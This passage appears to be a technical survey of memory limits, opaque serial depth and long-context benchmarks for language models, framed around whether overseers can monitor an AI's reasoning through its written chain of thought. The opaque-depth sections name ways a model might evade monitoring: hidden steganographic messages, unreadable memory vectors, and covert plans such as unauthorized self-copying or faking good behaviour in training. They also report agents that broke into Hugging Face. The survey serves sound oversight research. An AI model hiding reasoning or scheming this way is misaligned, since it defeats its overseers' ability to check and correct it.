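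A table that the model can search has no such limit. At 2 bits per parameter, storing ten billion facts of 20 bits each in the weights would take 100 billion parameters. In a file, the same facts would take up 25 GB, plus space for the keys used to find them. The model would then only have to learn how to look up an entry, which takes about the same number of parameters whether the table has ten thousand rows or ten billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

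Each lookup in the table takes time, and the model must start one when it is needed and use the right key. If an operator removes the table, the agent loses the facts stored there but keeps those in its weights. Anyone testing recall should therefore find out whether the answers come from the weights or the table, because a bound on what the weights can store does not limit what the agent can look up.

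### Tasks that need little memory

The recall bound applies to questions about particular details, and other tasks may need far less memory. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks of both kinds. An opponent picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a collection the learner knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed. In identification, the learner names a language after every string and must eventually settle on the right one. In generation, it only has to produce, from some point on, new strings that belong to the language.

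Kleinberg and colleagues prove that generation is possible without memory for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner reacts only to the current string and has no record of earlier strings or its own answers. The result requires the learner to answer with an infinite set of strings, because it cannot check whether a single string has already appeared. It also requires the opponent to repeat each string only finitely often, because otherwise one bad string could cause the same mistake forever.

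Suppose each language consists of the multiples of one prime number, with one language for every prime, and the target is the multiples of 3. When the learner receives 12, it can output the numbers that belong to every language containing 12, which are the multiples of 6. When it receives 45, it can output the multiples of 15. Both outputs are within the target, because the target is always one of the languages that contain the current number. Other collections need a more careful rule, since the languages that share a string may have only finitely many strings in common.

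The answers in this example are correct but cover only part of the target. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated how much coverage a learner can guarantee to reach again and again. For collections of five languages, the best guarantee without memory is one-sixth of the target. Remembering the most recent strings, however many, does not improve this guarantee, because the opponent can fill that memory with uninformative strings. If the learner chooses which strings to remember, one string raises the guarantee to a third, two raise it to a half, and three raise it to essentially the whole target.

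Identification is much more sensitive to lost memory. With a full record of the strings, a learner can identify the target language in any finite collection. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a learner remembering only its latest guess can fail on a collection of three languages.

This can happen with three languages: the even numbers plus 1, the even numbers plus 3, and the even numbers plus both 1 and 3. The opponent can keep repeating every string of the target, so a correct guess must survive any string of the language it names. Suppose the learner sees 2 and guesses the first language. If 1 comes next, it keeps that guess. If 3 then appears, the learner can't tell whether it has seen 1, so it can't distinguish the second language from the third, and the opponent never has to show 1 again. Starting with the second language leads to the same problem. Starting with the third also fails,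 because no string could change that guess.

Generation from these three languages is trivial because the learner can always answer "the even numbers". Identification also becomes possible if the learner's guess may differ from the target in finitely many strings. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every finite collection, a learner that remembers only its latest guess can settle on a language that meets this standard. In this example, all three guesses meet it.

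## Limits on reasoning that is not written out

Operators read the text that agents write to find out what the agents are doing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, investigators had few ways to reconstruct the attack other than reading the models' chains of thought (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

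The text an agent writes is a dependable record only if the agent has to write down the reasoning that matters. A forward pass can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to be written out. The TC0 bound expresses this limit as a class of problems and does not give the number of steps for any particular model. Knowing that number would give an overseer some basis for judging which plans an agent could form without writing them out.

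In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at the AI safety organization Redwood Research list plans that they expect to need many steps, such as starting an unauthorized copy of the model inside the company or behaving well in training to gain power later. They argue that a planner can consider many strategies at once but has to develop and revise any single strategy step by step. That seems plausible, but nobody has shown how many steps such a plan takes.

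### From readable nodes to a depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define the number an overseer would want. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can perform without passing through something people can read. The Google DeepMind researchers calculate it in three steps:

1. Treat the whole run as one large circuit, in which the output of each pass feeds into later passes.
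2. Mark the nodes that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens.
3. Find the longest path that runs from one marked node to another without meeting a third, and count the operations along it.

An operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one level. Adding n numbers therefore takes about log₂ n levels, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

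The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 operations.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the results in pairs (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which takes 4.
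- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the results (2), which takes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, a huge table of stored answers would give every network a small depth. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a circuit they can write down, which is an upper bound on the true depth.

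### Gemma 3 and the length of the window

Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model from 2025, has 62 layers. Each has a depth of 165 + 2·log₂ of the number of tokens it can attend to. In 52 of the layers, that number is 1,024, so each has a depth of 185. The other ten attend to the whole text of T tokens. Looking up the input token and scoring the possible output tokens add another 52. The total is

52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2·log₂T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20·log₂T.

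At the model's full length of 128,000 tokens, log₂T rounds up to 17, and the depth is 11,662 operations. Most of these are levels in long sums, so the figure does not mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning in one pass.

Lengthening the window from 2^17 to 2^20 tokens raises the limit on serial work without writing by only 3 × 20 = 60, or about half a percent. The limit on recall rises eightfold, because the window can hold eight times as many bits.

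The calculation takes several hours by hand, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that reads a network's code and returns a bound within seconds. For the Gemma 3 models, its bounds are about 28% too high, partly because it often counts adding a constant as a separate step when the constant could be included in a sum the network already computes.

They used the program to study mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. One such model, with 91 billion parameters, had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that the design probably reduces depth. But the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens. With 28 layers, Gemma's depth would be around 6,600, so the number of layers explains about two-thirds of the difference.

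A later comparison using the same program found the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which is not one. All four figures are upper bounds, so either difference may arise because the program came closer to the shallowest possible circuit for one model than for the other.

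### How the bound grows in other designs

The table compares designs with L layers, width D (the length of the list of numbers for each token) and T tokens, of which R are steps of reasoning. In the example, L = 62, D = 2^13, T = 2^17 and R = 1,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the results are useful only for comparison with one another.

| Design | Growth of the bound | Example |
| --- | --- | ---: |
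| Transformer with written reasoning | L × (log T + log D) | 1,860 |
| Text diffusion with readable steps | L × (log T + log D) | 1,860 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1,700,000 |
| Transformer with continuous latent reasoning | R × L × (log T + log D) | 1,860,000 |

In a transformer, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, so it passes through each layer at most once before it reaches an output token. In a recurrent network, the state also passes from token to token within the same layer, so information can pass through that layer once for every token in the text.

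In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back into the first layer instead of a written token. If people cannot read those activations, the path continues through all 1,000 passes. A text diffusion model produces many tokens at once and revises them repeatedly, so its bound stays low only if people can read the text after each revision.

The figure for recurrent networks is too high for some designs, such as Mamba. Sheffield and colleagues note that Mamba usually runs one token at a time, but that an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel with a logarithmic increase in depth. This calculation can combine updates in pairs, much as a network could combine the cup rearrangements discussed earlier. Mamba's depth is therefore only moderately greater than a comparable transformer's.

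Looping a transformer's layers multiplies its depth by the number of loops, which was 32 in the earlier example of Zhou and Lu's construction.

### Readable and unreadable memory

Persistent memory can leave the bound unchanged or remove it. Suppose an agent based on Gemma 3 27B works for 1,000 sessions, reading a file at the start of each one and saving its results to that file at the end.

If the file contains text that people can read, every path from one session to the next passes through a readable node. The depth therefore stays at 11,662, no matter how large the file grows or how many sessions follow.

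If the file contains activation vectors, the model can load a vector, process it further and save the result for the next session. After 1,000 sessions, the longest unreadable path can be about 11.7 million operations long, and each further session extends it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no formula based only on layers, tokens and width can bound the depth of such a system. A formula could include the number of times the system writes to memory, but they expect the resulting bound to be too high to be reassuring.

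The size of a memory store does not show how much hidden reasoning it allows. A single vector of 5,376 sixteen-bit numbers takes up about 11 KB and can carry unfinished reasoning from session to session. An agent with that vector and no growing storage is still a finite-state system, yet its opaque serial depth has no limit. An agent with an ever-growing folder of readable notes can exceed every finite-state limit, but its opaque serial depth stays that of a single pass. An operator who requires readable memory can therefore keep the depth bound without restricting how much the agent stores.

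A transformer's cache also consists of activation vectors, but it does not remove the bound. The vectors from one layer feed only into higher layers, so a path through the cache can pass through each layer at most once. Sending the results of late layers back to early ones can remove the bound. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a looped transformer whose loops share a cache, where the depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

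### A version that developers can settle before training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which nodes are readable. Sheffield and colleagues replace that choice with a set of rules and call the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A node counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned to produce human-understandable material there in its initial training. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
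- Nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning, such as vectors or invented tokens.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, for example as a code for its activations.
- Training does not send gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, back through the node from later parts of the computation.

A developer can check these conditions before training starts, using the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. But the measure does not reflect how ordinary later training changes the text, so a model's NLS depth stays the same even if its chain of thought gradually turns into gibberish.

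For a model that reasons in text, a whole run has the same NLS depth as one pass at the longest context. Compaction, memories and messages between agents do not add to it, as long as they consist of text. If agents store or exchange unreadable vectors, the longest chain of those vectors determines the depth. Weight updates during a run also add to the depth, since they can carry information from late layers back to early ones, but training between runs does not.

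The same weights can have different depths in different deployments, for example if an operator allows a longer context or more loops on hard questions. Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking mainly the greatest depth that occurs in practice. They don't count the computer that an agent controls, so a program that runs for a billion steps in a tool call adds no depth. An overseer can read the program and its output, but has to examine them separately to learn what the program did.

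Sheffield and colleagues also count any function of two 32-bit values as one operation, which lets them merge steps that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count separately. Together with more parallel computation, this lowers the depth bound for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954, from 4,490 in the DeepMind calculation. A depth figure therefore means little unless the method is stated. For models whose designs are secret, Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, using the same method for both.

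### The trend in open models and the depth of Astra

No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, according to Sheffield and colleagues. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so a model needs about 16 times as many of these parameters to double its depth. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers divide it between parameters and data as before, depth will double every three to four years.

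Two recent models lie above the trend. Kimi K3's extra depth comes from its recurrent layers, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a modest cause for concern. They attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, to a flaw in their definition. Each of its 61 layers runs a series of tiny adjustments twice, and each run adds 100 to the path, for a total of 12,200. The adjustments involve only 16 numbers at a time and no learned parameters, so they could hardly contain a hidden plan.

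Outsiders have little information about closed models. According to Kahn, the technology publication *The Information* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra loops part of its network. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Other experts worried less about Astra than about companies that might later use many more loops. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

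If that statement is accurate and covers the whole path between readable tokens, it rules out anything like 1,000 steps of latent reasoning. It gives no absolute figure, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and it does not compare Astra with the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Even a doubling would equal three or four years of growth at the rate open models have been getting deeper.

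Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out that loops do not prevent a model from writing out its reasoning. Loops may let it write fewer intermediate tokens, but so would a larger model. But running the same layers twice doubles the depth without adding parameters, while doubling it by scaling up along the historical trend takes about 16 times as many parameters.

### DiffusionGemma and the choice of readable nodes

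DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model based on Gemma 4 26B A4B, shows that the limit on unwritten reasoning depends heavily on which nodes count as readable. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 steps. Each step passes to the next the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the likely tokens.

If people cannot read the vectors, the longest path runs through all 48 steps and has a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma model. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the depth is typically about a third of this maximum. If people can read the vectors, the path ends after each step, and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

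Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors are readable. They reduced each vector to the tokens with a probability above 3%. Scores on programming, mathematics and science tests did not fall, so the model did not need the rest of the information for those tasks. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text, so the vectors seem to be mostly guesses about the answer.

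This evidence is good, but it covers only one model and the tasks tested. The unmodified model still passes on the full vectors, and Engels and colleagues warn that heavier training on results could make them harder to read. The rules for NLS depth do not count the vectors as readable, so Sheffield and colleagues class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model. When an ordinary model feeds back a blend of likely tokens instead of a single token, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blend as readable, but the NLS rules do not.

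To decide such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the computation from the node alone, or asking whether training rewarded the node for resembling human text. One can also replace the text with a paraphrase. If the model then does worse, it may have relied on something in the wording that people do not see, although unfamiliar phrasing can also lower its score.

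### Readable text that does not explain the answer

People may be able to read every intermediate text and still not know how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. The model first wrote 9, then filled in the reasoning, and then changed the answer to 8. Someone who saw only the final text would wrongly think the model settled on 8 before it wrote the reasoning.

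In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". An overseer would need the intermediate versions to see the 3.

Despite these cases, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor overall as Gemma 4 in tests where a monitor had to infer facts about a model's reasoning from its output. One reason may be that long answers span many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, like an ordinary transformer.

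Ordinary chains of thought usually explain the answer, because models learned to reason from human writing. But low depth does not guarantee this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in principle hide messages in normal-looking text. The bound shows that a long computation must pass through the text, but a reader may not recognize it there.

### What a model does within the bound

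An upper bound on depth also doesn't establish how much a model achieves in a single pass. *Think Fast*, a 2026 set of tests, measures this by asking for answers without written reasoning. The LessWrong post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applies these tests to Astra. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long they take a human. It was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and the post's rough guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes.

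The guess of 19 minutes depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail harder tests. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, so the set had too few hard tasks to show where Astra begins to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer tests gave 2.5 hours. The post's analysis then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of any new tasks of 2 to 4 hours.

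The scores on individual tests do not depend on that assumption. On competition mathematics, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 39% for GPT-5.5 to 77% for Astra. Greater depth, better training or a larger network may have contributed, and the depth figures are not enough to separate these causes.

Astra's accuracy also rose by about 12 percentage points when the numbers from 1 to 500 followed a mathematics problem in the prompt. The numbers are irrelevant to the problem and barely change the depth, but they give the network 500 or more extra positions in which to work in parallel. Opaque serial depth does not cover this parallel capacity, so Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, the total number of operations a system can perform without passing through readable text. This total would rise sharply if thousands of agents began to exchange activation vectors, even if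 the depth grew only a little.

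## Measuring how much of its memory a system can use

The number of bits a system stores is only an upper limit on its usable memory. Measuring how much it can use requires a test, and the result depends on what the model has to do with the stored text.

### Estimating the usable part

A tester picks a task with an adjustable load, such as the number of facts to remember, and raises the load until accuracy drops below a chosen level. The load at that point, converted to bits, is an estimate of usable memory for that task.

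Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, did this for 30 open models. In each prompt, they listed one or more bindings, each pairing an entity with its task, and asked for the task of one entity picked at random. The tasks came from a pool of 25, so a random guess is right 4% of the time. A model's binding capacity is the smallest number of bindings at which its accuracy falls below the midpoint between guessing and its accuracy with one binding. For a model that gets 96% right with one binding, the midpoint is 50%.

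One choice out of 25 carries about 4.6 bits, so six bindings carry about 28 bits. The Pythia models had capacities of 3 to 6 bindings, but their context window of 2,048 tokens can hold more than 30,000 bits. The whole list was still in the window when the models were questioned, so the recall bound cannot explain their errors.

### Size against training

The five Pythia models in the comparison range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. From smallest to largest, their capacities were 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4. The newer Qwen2.5 models had capacities of 3, 10, 24 and 16 at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The test could not record more than 24, so the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had at least six times the capacity of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

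Across the models tested, the median capacity was 3 for those with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. The groups overlap, since the older OPT-6.7B reached the ceiling and the newer OLMoE only reached 6. OLMo-2's capacity stayed at 16 through every stage of further training to follow instructions.

These results suggest that training matters more than size, but a second measurement in the same study makes that less certain. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested twelve models of up to 3 billion parameters with finer steps and longer lists. Capacity rose with the 0.82 power of the number of parameters, so a model twice as large could handle about 1.8 times as many bindings. After they controlled for size, the age of the training recipe had no detectable effect, although only three of the eleven models in that analysis had newer recipes.

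The two measurements also differ for individual models. OPT-1.3B had a capacity of 10 in the first and about 38 in the second. The GPT-2 models scored 3 in the first, but in the second they did too poorly with a single binding to qualify.

The study therefore shows that a larger model does not always have more usable memory. It does not identify which part of the training makes the difference, because the newer models differ from the older ones in data, architecture and optimization. None of the models has more than 12 billion parameters, so the measured capacities are weak evidence about current frontier models.

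### How the estimate goes wrong

A wrong answer does not show whether the model lost the fact or failed to find it. If a model gets 52% right where guessing gives 4%, it may have kept half the facts and found all of those, or kept all the facts and found half. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that any recall curve fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the model's internal activations and see which answers change.

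The choice of baseline can also hide a loss. In another test, 256 tokens of irrelevant text separated the list from the question. Capacity fell by about half when measured against each model's single-binding accuracy without this filler, but hardly changed when measured against its single-binding accuracy with the filler. The second baseline leaves out the drop in single-binding accuracy that the filler causes, which was 54 percentage points for Pythia-410M.

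Most tests have one question per prompt, but real tasks may require many facts at once. If a model recalls each of ten facts with 95% accuracy, it gets all ten right between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on how often the errors coincide. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 60%.

Some errors come from the form of the answer. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), models had to name the contents of a box after several changes. CodeLlama-13B often failed to answer "nothing" for an empty box, and its accuracy doubled when empty boxes were left out.

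An easier method is to measure perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts the next token, but *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) cites studies that found low perplexity to be a poor sign of good results on long-context tasks.

### Finding one item and finding many

The simplest long-context test is the needle in a haystack, in which the model has to find one sentence in a long, unrelated text. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, note that frontier models now do this reliably in texts of a million tokens or more. The model needs the same amount of information however long the text is, so a perfect score shows only that it can retrieve a sentence from any part of its context window.

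In a harder version, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), a long conversation contains repeated, similar requests, and the model must reproduce the response to a specified one (*TrajLong*, 2026). In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on a version with eight similar requests, at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a million-token window, averaged 85 out of 100 on lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 50 over the whole range. These averages weight each range of lengths by its size, so they imply an average of about 45 between 128,000 and a million tokens.

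The same model scored 98 over the whole range on in-context learning, where it had to infer how to label new items from many examples in the prompt. A model can miss some of the examples and still do well on such a task, whereas MRCR requires it to retrieve one particular text. A model can therefore use much more of its memory at a million tokens for one task than for another.

Huang and colleagues combined all their tests into an overall score. Extending the range from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered this score by 24% on average. The drops ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Some of these losses may come from smaller context windows, because the harness cut the middle out of any text too long for a model.

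### Combining items across a document

Other tests require the model to connect facts from different parts of the text. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) gave models descriptions of recent scientific papers with their references, mixed with unrelated text. The model had to work out whether a chain of citations connected two papers, which of several papers a chain could reach, or how many papers it could reach in total.

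Accuracy fell as the chains got longer. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 75% on chains of eight papers to 54% on chains of 32. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 83% and 87% on chains of up to 16 papers, then fell to 59% at 32. Counting was the hardest task. Four of the eight models never gave a correct count, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 79% to 25% as the group of connected papers grew from 100 to 250.

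The length of the text seemed to matter less. Between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna stayed around 40%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with at most 100 questions per setting, the test could easily miss a real drop as large as Gemini's.

Another experiment suggests that the weaker models stopped searching too early. On multiple-choice questions that always had a correct option, GPT-5.6 Luna got 68% right. When Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these", which was never correct, Luna chose it in 85 of 100 cases and its accuracy fell to 14%. It also wrote about half as much before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%. The relevant facts were in the context window both times, so Luna's score fell because it searched less, rather than because it had less storage.

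### Tracking a changing state

In a fourth kind of test, later text changes facts that came earlier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which divides such tasks into four levels by how a program may change its variables:

- **Write once:** the program sets x to 4, and x never changes.
- **Overwrite:** the program may later set x to 2.
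- **Update:** the new value depends on the old one, as when the program adds 5 to x.
- **Exchange:** variables can take each other's values, as when x and y swap.

Each level includes the ones before it. Tracking the five cups from the section on written reasoning belongs to the last level, although it takes only seven bits of memory.

Frontier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the first two levels. They got much worse on the other two as the sequences grew, and scored close to zero on the hardest problems. The paper also proves that an idealized transformer can solve every task on the first three levels at any length, so the failures on the third level probably come from what the models learned, not from the design of transformers in general.

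Models score much higher on these tests when they can write out their steps. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 models on running totals and similar tasks. Without written steps, the models got 84.9% right on a single arithmetic step but 31.7% after three to seven updates. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than 10% right. When the models had a larger output budget and were told to write out their steps, accuracy on the three-to-seven-update tasks was 88.0%, and the instructions accounted for most of the improvement.

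If each update had an independent 84.9% chance of success, the models would have averaged about 45% accuracy over three to seven updates. Their actual accuracy of 31.7% suggests that keeping track of the total adds errors beyond those of the arithmetic.

One possible reason is that models don't keep a running total. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) cites an analysis of internal activations which found that models gather the relevant facts when the question comes, instead of updating a state as they read. They handle removals with a fragile signal that suppresses the removed item.

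### Recursive Language Models

An agent does not have to read the whole text at once. In a Recursive Language Model, the design that Zhang and colleagues proposed, the long prompt stays outside the context window and the model writes programs to examine it:

1. The harness stores the prompt as a variable in a Python environment. It tells the model how long the prompt is, how it begins and how to access it.
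2. The model writes code that searches or splits the prompt. The code can also send any piece to a fresh model call, including from inside a loop.
3. The harness runs the code, keeps the results in variables and shows the model a shortened printout.
4. The model writes more code until it sets a final answer. The answer can be a variable, so it can be longer than the context window.

Suppose the prompt lists thousands of short questions, and the user asks whether more of them are about people or places. The model can write a loop that sends the questions in small batches to fresh model calls, stores the label for each question and counts the labels, so no call has to read the whole list. An ordinary coding agent can start sub-agents too, but it can't start thousands of them if it has to write out each request itself.

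Zhang and colleagues compared this design with several others, using GPT-5 for the main model and the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls. They used four tests:

- **CodeQA:** multiple-choice questions about a code repository.
- **BrowseComp-Plus:** questions whose answers require several documents out of 1,000.
- **OOLONG:** questions that depend on almost every line of the prompt, like the example above.
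- **OOLONG-Pairs:** their own variant, in which the answer depends on almost every pair of lines.

At depth 0, the code cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can make ordinary model calls, and at greater depths those calls can have their own Python environments. The scores are out of 100.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Prompt length, in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
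| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58 | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the prompt in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit in its 272,000-token context window. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file did slightly better than the recursive design, so most of the gain on this test comes from moving the text out of the window.

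OOLONG-Pairs is better evidence for the recursive design. GPT-5 alone got almost nothing right, even though its window is about eight times as long as the prompts. Yang and colleagues proved that, with long enough windows, recursive calls of a fixed depth add no computational power beyond what summaries give. The gap between GPT-5 alone and the recursive design therefore concerns how well a model uses its text, not what it could compute in theory.

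The comparison has some weaknesses. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions and OOLONG has 50, so small differences mean little. The compaction agent used GPT-5 nano, an even smaller model, to write its summaries, which put the agent at a disadvantage.

At depth 1, the average cost per question ranged from $0.11 to $0.99. On OOLONG, it was $0.43, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. The typical recursive run was cheaper than a direct call, but a few runs in which the system had trouble finding an answer raised the average. Calls also ran one after another, which made the system slow.

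Greater depth sometimes lowered scores. With Qwen3-Coder, the OOLONG score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to errors in the model's code, which spread through the calls. Qwen3-Coder could also make thousands of calls for a simple task if its instructions did not include a warning. Other models sometimes returned their plan as the final answer.

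An independent reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), found similar problems. At depth 2, one DeepSeek v3.2 run took 741.5 seconds on a single question. In another case, calls that were supposed to find numbers in the prompt instead returned physical constants from the model's training.

A 2026 revision of Zhang and colleagues' paper adds a test of long reasoning. The recursive design raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its score rose from 36.6% to 93% on the chess problems but fell from 26% to 5.6% on the mathematics problems. Adding hints on how to divide each problem raised the overall score to 65.6%, so part of the difficulty is choosing how to divide the problem.

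### Whether separate contexts generalize better

Training on recursive runs can make models better at them. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 such runs from unrelated tasks, and its scores on the four tests rose by a median of 28%.

Separate contexts may also help a model learn rules that hold on longer problems. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a six-layer transformer on arithmetic expressions. One version read the full record of the computation so far, while the other, recursive version read only the current subproblem. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) with only the last digit kept, the recursive version opens a context for double(2) and gets 4, squares 4 to get 6 (the last digit of 16), and adds 1 to get 7.

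Both versions were almost perfect on records up to 595 tokens long, the limit in training. On records 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the recursive version got 99.3% right and the other version got 24.5%. Beyond five times the training length, the recursive version fell to 76.4% and the other to 9.7%. The recursive version declined because some of its individual contexts were longer than any in training.

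Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts. In the training examples, a value from an earlier step may happen to equal the final answer, and a network given the whole record can learn to copy it, while one given only the subproblem cannot. With enough examples, both versions did equally well on new problems like those in training, where the shortcuts still work.

The experiment supports separate contexts in general more than it supports Zhang and colleagues' design. The networks were tiny, and the training examples already divided each problem correctly. A GPT-5 agent has to divide the problem itself, and if it omits something relevant from a subproblem, the separate context makes the error harder to correct.

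### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A model can also fail at a long task even when the task's state is very small. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves.

With 15 disks there are 3^15, or 14,348,907, possible positions, so 24 bits are enough to record the current one. The solution takes 32,767 moves. A simple rule produces it by alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that uses another disk.

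In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), Apple researchers asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to write out every move of this puzzle. The models solved small puzzles, became unreliable at around eight disks and failed completely at around ten. Giving them the algorithm did not help much. The researchers called the failure a collapse in accuracy and questioned whether such models could reason generally.

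Storage cannot be the cause, because the positions of ten disks fit in 16 bits. The main remaining candidates are the length of the answer and the accumulation of errors.

Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the models had run into their output limits. This can be checked against the sizes at which they failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write about 64,000 tokens, and each move takes roughly ten tokens.

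| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The reply is right about 13 disks or more, where no model could have written the full list of moves within the token limit. It does not explain the failures at eight to ten disks. A model could have written the ten-disk solution six times within the limit, and Shojaee and colleagues reported that the models stopped reasoning well before they ran out of tokens.

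Accumulated error fits those sizes better. Suppose a model has an independent 0.3% chance of getting each move wrong. It then solves the seven-disk puzzle 68% of the time, eight disks 46%, nine disks 22% and ten disks 5%. Accuracy falls sharply at a constant error rate because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the models also reasoned less on the largest puzzles.

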